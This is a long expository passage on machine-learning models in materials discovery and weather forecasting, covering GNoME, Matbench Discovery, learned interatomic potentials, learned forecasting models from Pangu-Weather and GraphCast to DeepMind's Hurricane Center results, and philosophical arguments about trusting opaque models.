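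Ten structures are a small sample of GNoME's list. If a quarter of the list had no known counterpart, there would still be about a 6% chance that ten structures picked at random all had one, so tens of thousands of the structures could be more original than these. Cheetham and Seshadri expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds but had not found any.

Their survey of the whole list is stronger evidence. They tabulated the symmetry of every entry and found that the four most common symmetry types, all of which lack a centre of symmetry, made up about a third of the list. In the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of experimental structures, only one type without a centre of symmetry is among the 24 most common, and it accounts for about 1% of entries. Separating similar atoms artificially lowers a crystal's symmetry, so this pattern is what one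 would expect if the practice were widespread.

More than 41,000 entries in GNoME's list contain scarce or highly radioactive elements, such as actinium, which few laboratories could use. Cheetham and Seshadri also object to the word "materials", because chemists normally use it for compounds that have shown some use, and GNoME's list consists of proposed compounds. Merchant and colleagues had picked out 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, which might serve in solid-state batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri reply that these contain elements, such as tellurium and iodine, that let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltage.

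They did find the proposed compositions credible and the general approach sound. DeepMind did not lower its figures. In slides from October 2024, Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's developers, still listed more than 400,000 new stable materials and the 736 matches.

### Matbench Discovery

Before 2023, developers usually compared materials models by their average error in energy. Riebesell and colleagues designed Matbench Discovery, published in a journal in 2025, to score models on how well they identify the candidates a chemist should pursue.

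Developers may train their models on anything in a fixed version of the Materials Project. The test uses a different set of crystals, created by swapping elements in known structures, and the correct answers come from DFT calculations. To limit leakage, Riebesell and colleagues removed about 11,000 crystals whose structures matched ones in the training data. Each model receives a rough starting structure, because finding the exact positions of the atoms would require the DFT calculation that the model is supposed to replace. Of the 215,488 test crystals, 32,942 are on or below the Materials Project's hull.

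These are some of the results from late 2024:

| Model | Average error (meV per atom) | Stable crystals found | Crystals labelled stable that were |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquiformerV2 + DeNS | 36 | 86% | 77% |
| MACE | 57 | 80% | 58% |
| CGCNN+P | 113 | 69% | 39% |
| CGCNN | 138 | 61% | 44% |
| No model | 124 | 23% | 15% |

The last row is a baseline. Its error comes from always predicting the average value, and its percentages come from labelling crystals at random.

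MACE identified about 26,000 of the stable crystals but also labelled about 19,000 unstable ones as stable. CGCNN had a larger average error than the baseline, yet its "stable" labels were right almost three times as often. CGCNN+P, a variant of CGCNN, had a lower average error but less reliable "stable" labels, because more of its predictions fell close to the hull. Choosing between these two models by average error would therefore have favoured the one that wastes more of a laboratory's time.

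The main ranking uses the F1 score, which combines the last two columns:

F1 = 2 × found × right / (found + right)

The leading model's F1 score is 2 × 0.864 × 0.771 / (0.864 + 0.771), or 0.81. About 97% of the 10,000 crystals it ranked as most stable were stable.

Matbench Discovery is less strict than CASP because its answers are public and developers can test many versions of a model against them. The answers also come from DFT, so a perfect score would mean perfect agreement with DFT. Riebesell and colleagues warn that some of the crystals it counts as stable would be disordered in reality. Some of these crystals also compete with each other, so only about 20,000 of the roughly 33,000 counted as stable would stay on the hull if it included the test crystals.

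### Learned interatomic potentials and softening

The best models on this test are learned interatomic potentials. They predict the energy of any arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. A program can therefore move the atoms a little in the direction of the forces, recalculate and repeat until they settle. DFT programs follow the same procedure but take thousands of times longer. The program can also use a learned potential to simulate atoms in motion. DFT simulations of motion are routinely limited to a few hundred atoms and less than a billionth of a second.

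Merchant and colleagues trained such a potential on the DFT calculations from the GNoME search. They used it to predict which of 623 compositions not in its training data would conduct ions well, and its predictions agreed better with DFT simulations as they added training data.

In *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested three early general-purpose potentials, including MACE, on surfaces, defects, vibrations and moving ions. All three tended to predict energies and forces that were too low when atoms were far from their resting positions, as if the bonds were too soft. Deng and colleagues traced this to the training data, which came mostly from calculations in which atoms were settling into place and so were already near those positions.

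A potential with this fault can still rank stable crystals well, because stability depends on the energy of atoms at rest, but it can cause large errors when atoms move. If an ion needs 500 meV to hop to the next position in a battery material, a soft potential might put the barrier at 400 meV. The hopping rate depends on exp(−barrier/kT), and kT is about 26 meV at room temperature. The simulated ion would therefore hop exp(100/26), or nearly 50, times as often as the real one, and a poor conductor might look like an excellent one.

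Because the errors mostly go in the same direction, they are fairly easy to correct. If every force is 20% too low, a single DFT calculation on displaced atoms is enough to reveal it. Deng and colleagues found that retraining a potential with one such example added removed much of the softening for that material. Another remedy is to train on more varied data from the start. *Predicting energy and stability of known and hypothetical crystals using graph neural networks* (Pandey, Qu and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that models rank structures by energy more accurately if the training data include high-energy structures as well as stable ones. In 2024 researchers at Meta released more than 100 million DFT calculations, many of them on atoms far from their resting positions, and models trained on these data have since scored above 0.9 on Matbench Discovery.

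### Materials prediction in 2025–2026

Disorder has been harder to fix. Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, trained a neural network on experimental structures to predict from a chemical formula whether similar elements would share positions. It was right 90% of the time on test data held back from training, where always answering "ordered" would have been right 65% of the time. It classed as probably disordered 39 to 47% of the purely computed compounds in the Materials Project and 80 to 84% of those in GNoME.

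Jakob and colleagues consider the estimate quite uncertain because of distribution shift: GNoME's compounds often contain more elements than those the network learned from. They checked the network against the critics' findings. It classified as disordered nine of Cheetham and Seshadri's ten crystals, and 16 of 23 A-Lab products for which Leeman and colleagues had pointed to a known disordered version. If the estimate is even roughly right, most of GNoME's new entries describe an arrangement of atoms that a furnace would not produce. Jakob and colleagues still consider the database valuable, partly because an ordered structure can give a fair idea of a disordered material's properties.

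A more direct comparison gives a far lower number. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) searched experimental records for a disordered version of each of 50,000 GNoME structures and found one for 0.73%. The paper treats this figure as a lower bound because the records cover only compounds that somebody had already made, and GNoME deliberately explored combinations of elements that chemists had seldom tried.

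Newer models have run into the same problem. Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures directly, and its developers had a laboratory make one, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, to show that the method works. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) cites a later analysis arguing that the product belongs to a known family of disordered compounds. Researchers have started building models that generate disordered structures, though they have little data on such structures beyond the ICSD.

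Laboratories have made only a tiny share of the materials that models propose. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI methods for inorganic materials, contrasts millions of predicted stable structures with several hundred that laboratories had made when the predictions were published. Faster prediction won't close this gap by itself, because a hull calculation doesn't show how to make a compound. A failed synthesis also doesn't prove that a compound can't exist. In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, Smit and Garcia (2026) argue that the field needs chemical insight as well as AI because data are scarce and synthesis is complicated.

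### The study MIT disowned

For a few months, one paper seemed to be strong evidence that AI was already speeding up industrial materials research. In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It reported that a large company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in groups with randomly assigned start dates, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Newspapers covered it widely, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it.

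In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research questioned the results, and Acemoglu and Autor took the concerns to MIT. In May the university announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not publish its findings, citing student privacy. The paper had never named the company, so outsiders could not have asked it whether the experiment took place.

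## Weather models learned from data, 2022–2026

Like materials models, learned weather models get most of their training data from physics-based models. But a forecast can be checked against the weather within days, while it may be years before a laboratory tries to make a predicted crystal. Weather services already had the staff, archives and scores for checking forecasts, so they could judge the new models quickly.

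### Learning from reanalysis

The training data are a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. To make one, a weather centre takes a short forecast from a physics-based model, adjusts it to fit observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft, then starts the next forecast from the result, repeating this across several decades. The model provides physics-based estimates where there were no observations. Most leading learned models train on ERA5, a reanalysis from ECMWF, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*.

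Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, is an early example. Bi, Xie and colleagues trained it on 341,880 hourly snapshots of the globe from ERA5, covering 1979 to 2017 (*Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, 2023). Each snapshot contains 69 quantities, mostly winds, temperature, humidity and pressure-surface heights at 13 levels, for points a quarter of a degree apart. The network receives one snapshot and predicts a later one without being given the equations of motion. Training adjusts the network's roughly 64 million numbers to bring the prediction closer to the ERA5 snapshot for that time.

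To forecast further ahead, the program feeds the network's output back in as the next input. Errors build up with each step, so Bi and colleagues trained four networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and always used the longest step that fit in the remaining time. A 56-hour forecast takes two steps of 24 hours, one of 6 and two of 1. Training each network took about 16 days on 192 processors, but the finished system is more than 10,000 times faster than ECMWF's physics-based model.

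### Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and GenCast

FourCastNet, a learned model from 2022, was fast but much less accurate than ECMWF's model. Bi and colleagues, who developed Pangu-Weather, cite a survey in which researchers thought that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs" were needed before learned models could beat conventional ones. Pangu-Weather then beat ECMWF's model on every variable they tested, using data from 2018. Its five-day forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height had a root-mean-square error of about 30 metres, against 34 for ECMWF's. Its forecasts were generally about as accurate as those ECMWF's model made 10 to 15 hours closer to the event.

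Google DeepMind's *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023) reported that its GraphCast model was more accurate than ECMWF's main single forecast on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. DeepMind published GenCast, which produces an ensemble of forecasts, in *Nature* in December 2024. It beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations. These percentages are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a model that predicts the wind well at one height on day five will probably also predict it well at the next height on day six.

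The tests also used past weather, and Pangu-Weather had an advantage because it started from the reanalysis, which can include observations made some hours after the moment it describes. ECMWF's model had started from only the observations available at the time. Bi and colleagues acknowledged that this made their comparison of storm tracks somewhat unfair. In *The Rise of Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2024), Ben Bouallègue and colleagues at ECMWF removed the advantage by starting both models from the same operational chart. Pangu-Weather was still about as accurate as the physics-based model overall, but its maps were too smooth and its tropical cyclones too weak.

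### Why averaged errors reward blurred forecasts

This smoothness comes from how developers score a model during training. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, with winds of 100 kilometres an hour in the town it hits and 20 in the other. A forecaster who picks one town is exactly right half the time and wrong by 80 in both towns otherwise, so the mean squared error is (0 + 6,400) / 2, or 3,200. A forecaster who predicts 60 for both towns is always wrong by 40, so the mean squared error is 1,600. The second forecast scores better, although neither town will have a wind of 60.

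Training rewards blurred forecasts more as the forecast gets longer and the outcome less certain. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compares ways of finishing a model's training. Training a model on several steps in a row, so that errors days ahead counted too, improved its predictions of cyclone tracks but made the storms far too weak. A version trained further on single steps kept most of the improvement in track and predicted storm strength about as well as the physics-based model. Dacre (2026) found that learned models also underestimate the peak winds of midlatitude storms, though they match physics-based models on the storms' tracks.

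An ensemble can avoid the blur, because some runs can hit one town and some the other. GenCast generates each run by removing noise from a random starting point, much as AlphaFold 3 generates protein structures. DeepMind's next method, which Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trains the network on a score for whole ensembles, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For one quantity at one place it is

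CRPS = average |run − outcome| − ½ × average |run − another run|

Lower scores are better. The first term raises the score when runs are far from the outcome, and the second lowers it when they are spread out. If half the runs give a town a wind of 100 and half give it 20, they miss by 40 on average whichever occurs. Two runs picked at random also differ by 40 on average, and half of that is subtracted, so the score is 20. Forecasting 100 for one town and 20 for the other scores 40 on average, as does forecasting 60 for both. As with Brier's score for rain, forecasters get the best average CRPS by stating the real odds.

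But it scores each place separately, so an ensemble in which half the runs put the storm over both towns and half put it over neither would also score 20, even though the storm can hit only one. A referee raised this kind of objection to DeepMind's later hurricane paper, saying that the forecasts might be calibrated at every point and still get the overall weather pattern wrong (*Peer Review File, Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, 2026).

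DeepMind's method may avoid this because it makes small random changes to the network itself, which affect the whole map together. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that the method reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure in cyclones about as well as GenCast did, although the training score did not require it to. The paper leaves open how much of this result comes from the score and how much from the design of the network.

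### From benchmarks to daily use

Shared benchmarks such as WeatherBench 2 let developers compare their models on the same past weather. Weather services could also run a stricter test by scoring forecasts made before the weather occurred. The S1 record shows that they had scored daily forecasts this way for decades. In 2023 ECMWF began running Pangu-Weather and other outside models in real time beside its physics-based model, and that October it added its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS).

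ECMWF made the AIFS operational on 25 February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July, while continuing to run its physics-based model. It took about sixteen months to go from the first experimental AIFS forecasts to operational use, whereas Britain's Meteorological Office had needed more than a decade to adopt computer forecasts. Adoption was probably faster partly because the learned models produced the same kinds of maps as the physics-based ones, so meteorologists could use the scores and charts they already had. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* now publicly ranks learned and physics-based models every day.

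### DeepMind's model at the Hurricane Center

Hurricanes were a harder case, because a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart can't show a storm's strongest winds. A model trained only on such a grid therefore underestimates how strong hurricanes are. Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* that in 2025 the AIFS predicted hurricane tracks better than ECMWF's physics-based model but had essentially no skill at predicting their strength. ECMWF has since developed a learned correction for its strength forecasts, which Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*.

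DeepMind instead added storm records to its training data. Its model, WeatherNext Cyclones, learned from about 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and about 10 megabytes of records on nearly 5,000 storms, according to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers turned each record into maps. One marks the storm's centre with a smooth bump, and others give its top wind speed and size within 120 kilometres of the centre. The network learns to predict these maps together with the weather, and a separate program reads the storm's position and strength from them.

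Cangialosi and colleagues note that 2025 was the first season in which the US National Hurricane Center used such models in real-time operations. DeepMind's forecasts arrive more than six hours after the observations they start from, too late for the official forecast then due. The Center therefore takes the previous run and shifts it to match where the storm is now, as it also does with physics-based models. The average errors for 2025 were:

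| DeepMind's model / official forecast | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track (nautical miles) | 26.4 / 31.1 | 66.5 / 81.4 | 173.1 / 168.5 |
| Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | 27.5 / 27.3 | 45.3 / 52.6 | 87.3 / 111.9 |
| Atlantic wind speed (knots) | 9.4 / 9.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 21.9 / 20.4 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed (knots) | 8.6 / 7.9 | 12.9 / 10.5 | 16.7 / 14.2 |

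In 2025, DeepMind's model predicted Atlantic storm tracks better than the National Hurricane Center's forecasters at seven of the eight forecast ranges that the Center scores, and Pacific tracks better from 36 hours onwards. These results don't fit Hogsett's account for the National Weather Service, which says that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. The forecasters predicted Pacific wind speed better at every range. On Atlantic wind speed, the model was ahead at only three of the eight ranges and level at one, although Lowry says it beat the official forecasts over most periods.

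The comparison leaves out the season's first two Atlantic storms and first five Pacific storms because the model was not yet available. The five-day figures are based on 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts. The forecasters could see the model's output, as forecasters in the MAN/MOS programme could see MOS, so some of their accuracy may have come from the model. On Atlantic tracks up to four days ahead, they would have done better on average by copying the model, though they could not have known that when the season began.

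Four days before Hurricane Melissa made landfall, the National Hurricane Center predicted that a major hurricane would cross western Jamaica, with a track error of only 11 nautical miles, according to NOAA. Over the whole storm, DeepMind's model predicted the track about as well as the official forecast or slightly better, and much better than the other individual models.

The model's track forecasts were again more accurate than the official ones in the 2026 season up to 6 September, according to figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

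### The *Nature* paper

One or two seasons contain few storms, so Alet and colleagues also tested the model on 2023 and 2024. They chose its design using storms from 2022 and, for each test year, trained it only on earlier years. Five days ahead, its average track error was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble and 335 for GenCast. The error of ECMWF's ensemble reached 230 kilometres at about three and three quarter days, so the new model gave roughly 30 more hours of warning at the same accuracy. Three days ahead, its wind speed error was 3.75 knots lower than that of HAFS, a US physics-based model built for hurricanes.

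The model also improved forecasts of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Alet and colleagues scored these forecasts with the critical success index, which divides hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. The index ignores correct forecasts that nothing will happen, which are easy to make and inflated Finley's 96.6%. Finley's tornado forecasts score 0.23 (28/123) on this index. For rapid intensification, leading operational models scored just under 0.3 and DeepMind's model scored 0.5.

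In 2026 DeepMind increased the ensemble from 50 runs to 1,000, which helps forecast unlikely outcomes. If a disaster has a 1% chance under the model, a set of 50 runs has about a 60% chance of not including it, while about ten of 1,000 runs will show it. But more runs can't correct an error that all of them share.

Several people who checked the model also co-wrote the paper, including Franklin, Hogsett and Cangialosi, the lead author of the Center's verification report. This overlap matters less than it would for a test on private data, because DeepMind published the forecasts before the storms' outcomes were known. One referee had also evaluated the live forecasts independently and found them better than existing models at giving probabilities for storm strength and rapid intensification. The referee warned against treating the problem as solved, and noted that scoring only the storms that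 every model predicted could favour a cautious model that misses many storms.

Nobody has fully explained why the model predicts storm strength so well. Meteorologists had thought that predicting strength required a fine grid, because it depends on small-scale processes near a storm's core. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that even a version with grid points 111 kilometres apart does well, and calls the reason an open research question. Alet and colleagues suggest that the large-scale weather contains more information about a storm's strength than anyone had recognised. If so, meteorologists may have learned from the model's scores that this information exists before knowing what it is.

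### Tests of physical behaviour

A model with a good record may have learned how the atmosphere responds to disturbances, or only how weather usually continues. Hakim and Masanam tested which was true of Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) by giving it situations unlike any in its training data. They held the atmosphere steady at an average of many days' weather and added one disturbance at a time.

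Hakim and Masanam ran four experiments on the model. When they heated a patch of the tropics, it produced the nearby winds that a classical theory predicts, and waves that spread towards the poles. A disturbance in the North Pacific jet stream grew into a cyclone with realistic fronts. When they changed only the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, the winds came into balance with the pressure over about six hours. A low-pressure area in the subtropical Atlantic became a hurricane if it was deep enough at the start, but not if they removed all the moisture from the air. They concluded that the model encodes realistic physics in all four experiments. The test without moisture is particularly good evidence, since the training data contain no dry atmosphere to copy. However, the responses could still be too strong or too weak, even if they look realistic.

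In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023), Tobias Selz and George Craig started Pangu-Weather forecasts from slightly different states and measured how quickly the forecasts diverged. In physics-based models, tiny differences grow very fast at first. This "butterfly effect" limits how far ahead anyone could forecast, however good the observations. In Pangu-Weather, tiny differences did not grow this fast, so a researcher who trusted the model would wrongly conclude that better observations could extend forecasts without limit. When the initial differences were as large as the errors in current estimates of the atmosphere's state, Pangu-Weather behaved much more like a physics-based model.

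The fault therefore has little effect on tomorrow's forecast but is a serious problem for research on predictability. It may come from training, because amplifying differences too small for the reanalysis to show reliably does not reduce a model's average error. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examines probabilistic learned models, and *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) considers whether such behaviour is a bug or a feature of accurate models.

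### Storms stronger than any in training

Forecasters most need warning of storms that have few precedents. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could forecast tropical cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They retrained FourCastNet without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. The retrained model was about as accurate on ordinary global weather as one trained on all the data, but it could not extrapolate from weaker cyclones to forecast Category 5 storms accurately.

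They also trained versions on data that lacked strong storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. These versions had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in the ocean where strong storms had been left out, which suggests that a model can apply what it learned in one region to another. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) describes a real example. In April 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as the region's highest total in the training data, and GraphCast forecast the storm eight days ahead. The paper attributes this to similar storms elsewhere in the world in GraphCast's training data, and reports no sign that the model extrapolated from weaker ones.

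Alet and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extreme events. They show that better training data and an ensemble can remove much of this weakness. But their storm records include many Category 5 hurricanes, so they have not repeated the experiment that FourCastNet failed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* also found in October 2026 that recent probabilistic models could predict a cyclone's location better than physics-based ones, but still had calibration errors and made biased forecasts of its strength.

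Learned models fail more clearly when the whole climate changes. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, describes a project that raised ocean temperatures uniformly in several learned models of the atmosphere. The models' responses differed widely and were mostly unreliable. According to Gavin, this is because their predictions depend on learned correlations continuing to hold. For example, tomorrow's temperature is usually close to today's, so a learned model may keep the air cool above an ocean that has suddenly warmed.

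This result is compatible with Hakim and Masanam's conclusion because the tests measure different abilities. A model could learn how local disturbances develop from the many lows, jet streams and patches of warm sea in real weather, but real weather contains no example of every ocean warming at once. Hurricane forecasters can rely on a model that fails the warming test, but climate scientists can't.

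### How far learned models still depend on physics

ECMWF's physics-based model helped produce ERA5 and also supplies the starting point for each new forecast. This starting point, called the analysis, is an estimate of the current weather that combines observations with the model's previous short forecast. The AIFS and DeepMind's hurricane model both start from this analysis, so neither could run in its present form if ECMWF switched off its physics-based system. The shared training data may also matter more than network design, since ECMWF finds that many differently built models trained on ERA5 have about the same skill.

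A learned model can forecast better than the physics-based model used to produce its training data. That data, called a reanalysis, is a decades-long record in which observations correct the physics-based model's forecasts every few hours. The network learns from this record what the atmosphere did next, so it avoids some of the errors that the physics-based model makes when observations don't correct it.

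Physics-based models also remain useful beside learned ones because they make different mistakes. Alet and colleagues simulated adding DeepMind's model to the Hurricane Center's averages of several other models, with weights chosen using 2022 storms. Track errors fell by 28% on average and wind speed errors by 6%. The older average alone predicted wind speed better than DeepMind's model at long range, and the combination predicted it better than either at ranges up to five days.

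ECMWF's AI-DOP project (for "direct observation prediction") is trying to do without the analysis by training networks to predict future observations from past ones. *GraphDOP* (2024) describes an early version that used only historical satellite and conventional measurements, with no reanalysis or physics-based forecast. This could give the network information that a reanalysis discards, since ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations.

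In June 2025 ECMWF (2025) reported that AI-DOP's forecasts for the upper air were still one to two days behind those of the physics-based model, so its five-day forecast was about as good as the physics-based model's forecast for day six or seven. Near the ground, its forecasts were competitive. By November 2026 a prototype was running in real time. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the prototype reads the last 30 hours of observations in six-hour blocks and can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest ones. It has to cope with missing, late and faulty data, problems that researchers can fix in advance when they test on past data. AI-DOP shows that a useful forecast doesn't require a physics-based model, but the best learned forecasts still start from the output of one.

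### Forecasters and the public

Both weather services expect to keep human forecasters. Ramsdale (2026) of the Met Office argues in *Beyond the forecast* that human expertise still matters in the age of AI. Hogsett says the Hurricane Center needs experts to weigh forecasts from a growing number of models and turn them into one clear message about risk. Lowry adds that people collect and check the data, know the models' biases and notice when a storm changes suddenly.

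The Center's scores partly support this. From 2023 to 2025, its forecasters detected more cases of rapid intensification than the guidance available to them. Their long-range tracks also changed less from one forecast to the next than those of several leading models, which helps people plan evacuations. But most of these seasons came before DeepMind's model was available, so the forecasters' advantage on rapid intensification may not last.

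The public has less confidence in the new methods than forecasters do. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast* (August 2026) reports the results of a Met Office survey of 6,000 UK adults. In the survey, 87.7% were confident in forecasts from physics-based models and 49.4% in forecasts from machine learning. The share who were "very confident" was 30% for physics-based forecasts and 11% for machine learning.

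Few respondents are likely to have compared the two methods' records, and most could not follow the calculations of either a physics-based model or a neural network. Their answers may mainly reflect that they have used physics-based forecasts for decades and heard about the neural-network kind only recently. Edward Pope, who led the study, thinks weather services need to show the value of the new methods openly and in ways that matter to people, because a better forecast helps only if people act on it.

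## What philosophers say justifies relying on an opaque model

Edward Pope advises weather services to show people the value of learned forecasts. His advice assumes that a good record is reason enough to rely on a predictor. Scientists do rely on models they can't follow, but philosophers disagree about what justifies this and whether a good record is enough.

### Is a good record enough?

The best-developed case for relying on an opaque process comes from work on computer simulation. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that if people had to check every step behind a result before they were entitled to believe it, nobody could be entitled to believe the results of a large simulation, because nobody can check every step. They reject this requirement, drawing on Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that people have good grounds for a belief if it comes from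 a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, because getting a good cup from one today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely.

Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are justified in believing what a reliable process produces.
2. A simulation is reliable if its results are trustworthy most of the time.
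3. People can find out whether they are without following the simulation's steps.
4. So people can be justified in believing the results of a simulation they can't follow.

The third premise needs the most support, and they list four kinds of evidence for it: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successes and failures, and expert judgement, which they consider weak by itself. By "verification" they mean checking that a program solves its equations correctly, which is not how weather services use the word. Robustness analysis means checking whether differently built models agree. Each kind of evidence must also be reliable. For example, a simulation that depends on random numbers is no more reliable than the program that generates them. They admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

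A learned model has fewer of these supports than a simulation. Pangu-Weather was not given equations of the atmosphere to solve, so there are none to verify. Agreement among learned weather models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most leading ones train on the same reanalysis. Durán (2025) himself writes that it is hard to show the scientific merits of such algorithms from established knowledge or from their fit to data. In practice, users depend heavily on a model's track record.

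According to Rathkopf, the philosopher of science Eamon Duede calls relying on a model's track record alone "brute inductivism". The objection is that the model's successes were all on past cases, and new cases may differ. Durán and Formanek could reply that they claim only that a process reliable in one situation will probably be reliable in a similar one. But users still have to know which situations are similar, and they can't learn that from a score. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones failed on Category 5 storms, and users could not have predicted this from its scores on ordinary weather without also knowing what was missing from the training data.

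### Using a model only for ideas

Duede's own solution is to use opaque models as a source of ideas. Philosophers have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. A chemist can get an idea from a dream and then justify it by experiment. Similarly, Duede argues, if scientists test a model's idea by some other method, the model isn't part of the evidence, so its opacity can't weaken the result.

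One of Duede's examples comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometric measurements and its signature, a number from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from the measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, far more often than chance. They found that three of the measurements accounted for most of this accuracy and used those three to formulate a conjecture. The first version failed on specially constructed knots, so they refined it and proved the new version with an argument that does not depend on the network.

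Rathkopf objects that scientists also use models to decide what to believe and do. The forecasting service OpenSnow uses GenCast, DeepMind's ensemble weather model, to help backcountry skiers make daily decisions. This use makes sense only if the forecast gives skiers a reason to act before anyone has seen the weather. Duede can answer that his argument was never meant for such uses, and he accepts that opacity matters when people treat an output as a finding or base an important decision on it.

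That answer preserves Duede's argument but makes it much narrower. It fully covers the knot theorists but doesn't help hurricane forecasters. When Papin forecast Melissa's track, no one could independently test the learned models' predictions first, because only the storm's actual path would show whether they were right.

### Constraints and confidence scores

Rathkopf thinks that forecasters and biologists have reasons to trust a model beyond its track record. He asks which hallucinations, the plausible errors that generative models produce, damage science. He calls an error "corrosive" if it changes what a scientist concludes, is not a deliberate simplification, and there is no known way to tell where such errors are likely. An invented stretch of protein is therefore not corrosive if it carries a clear warning.

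He argues that two practices keep most errors from being corrosive in well-developed fields. One is to build theory into training. By his account, developers train AlphaFold 3 with penalties for predictions that place atoms too close together or give bonds impossible lengths, and GenCast is trained on a reanalysis that is consistent with physical laws. Chemists know about bond lengths from evidence largely independent of the protein archive, so a prediction that fits both has better support than one that fits the archive alone.

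The other practice is to screen outputs by confidence. AlphaFold's confidence scores mark doubtful regions, and GenCast's runs diverge when the forecast is uncertain. Meteorologists check an ensemble's confidence with the spread–skill ratio:

spread–skill ratio = typical spread of the runs / typical error of their average

If the runs typically differ from their average by 2 degrees and the average is off by 4 degrees, the ratio of spread to error is 0.5 and the ensemble is overconfident. Rathkopf reports that GenCast's ratio stayed close to 1 over a range of lead times.

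A model that gets the structure wrong may get its confidence wrong too. Rathkopf replies that the confidence scores needn't be infallible, as long as they rise and fall with accuracy over many cases. But people can learn whether they do only by comparing past scores with past outcomes, so this half of the argument also rests on a track record. Rathkopf's main text describes AlphaFold's score as a measure of agreement among several predictions, though a footnote correctly describes it as the output of a part of the network trained to predict errors. This matters because random errors would show up as disagreement between runs, but a trained estimate can be wrong in the same way every time.

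The appeal to theory adds something that a track record can't, though perhaps less than Rathkopf hopes. When Masters and colleagues tested altered binding pockets, some predictions had overlapping atoms, which physical constraints should rule out. The constraints seem to work best on natural proteins, where the track record is already good. Rathkopf does not extend his conclusion to general-purpose AI systems, and is undecided whether they could become equally reliable.

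### Explaining a model and explaining nature

People may want a model to help them understand the world as well as predict it. Sullivan (2022) begins *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* with a medical model that predicts schizophrenia, severe diabetes and other conditions more accurately than its competitors but is more opaque. Sullivan argues that understanding from such a model is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by its opacity. Many philosophers would instead expect the model to provide less understanding than a simple one.

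Sullivan's argument relies on a comparison with toy models, the deliberately simplified models that scientists use to think about a problem. Toy models misdescribe the world, but scientists learn from them when they have evidence of how the model relates to it. They can have that kind of evidence for an opaque model too. Until they do, according to Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026), Sullivan thinks the model offers only a how-possibly explanation, an account of how the phenomenon might come about. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan adds that a learned model can be useful without resembling what it models.

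The finding that Pangu-Weather produced no hurricane in completely dry air fits this view well. It is evidence that the network has captured hurricanes' real dependence on moisture, and Hakim and Masanam obtained it without following the network's calculations. However, meteorologists already knew that hurricanes need moisture, so they could recognise the right answer. Link uncertainty is harder to reduce where scientists have no such theory to check the model against.

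Many scientists hope to get around a model's opacity with software that explains the model, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected its prediction. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that such explanations can't be enough. Scientists test whether a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happened, and whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Even perfect results on both tests would not show whether the model works the way nature does.

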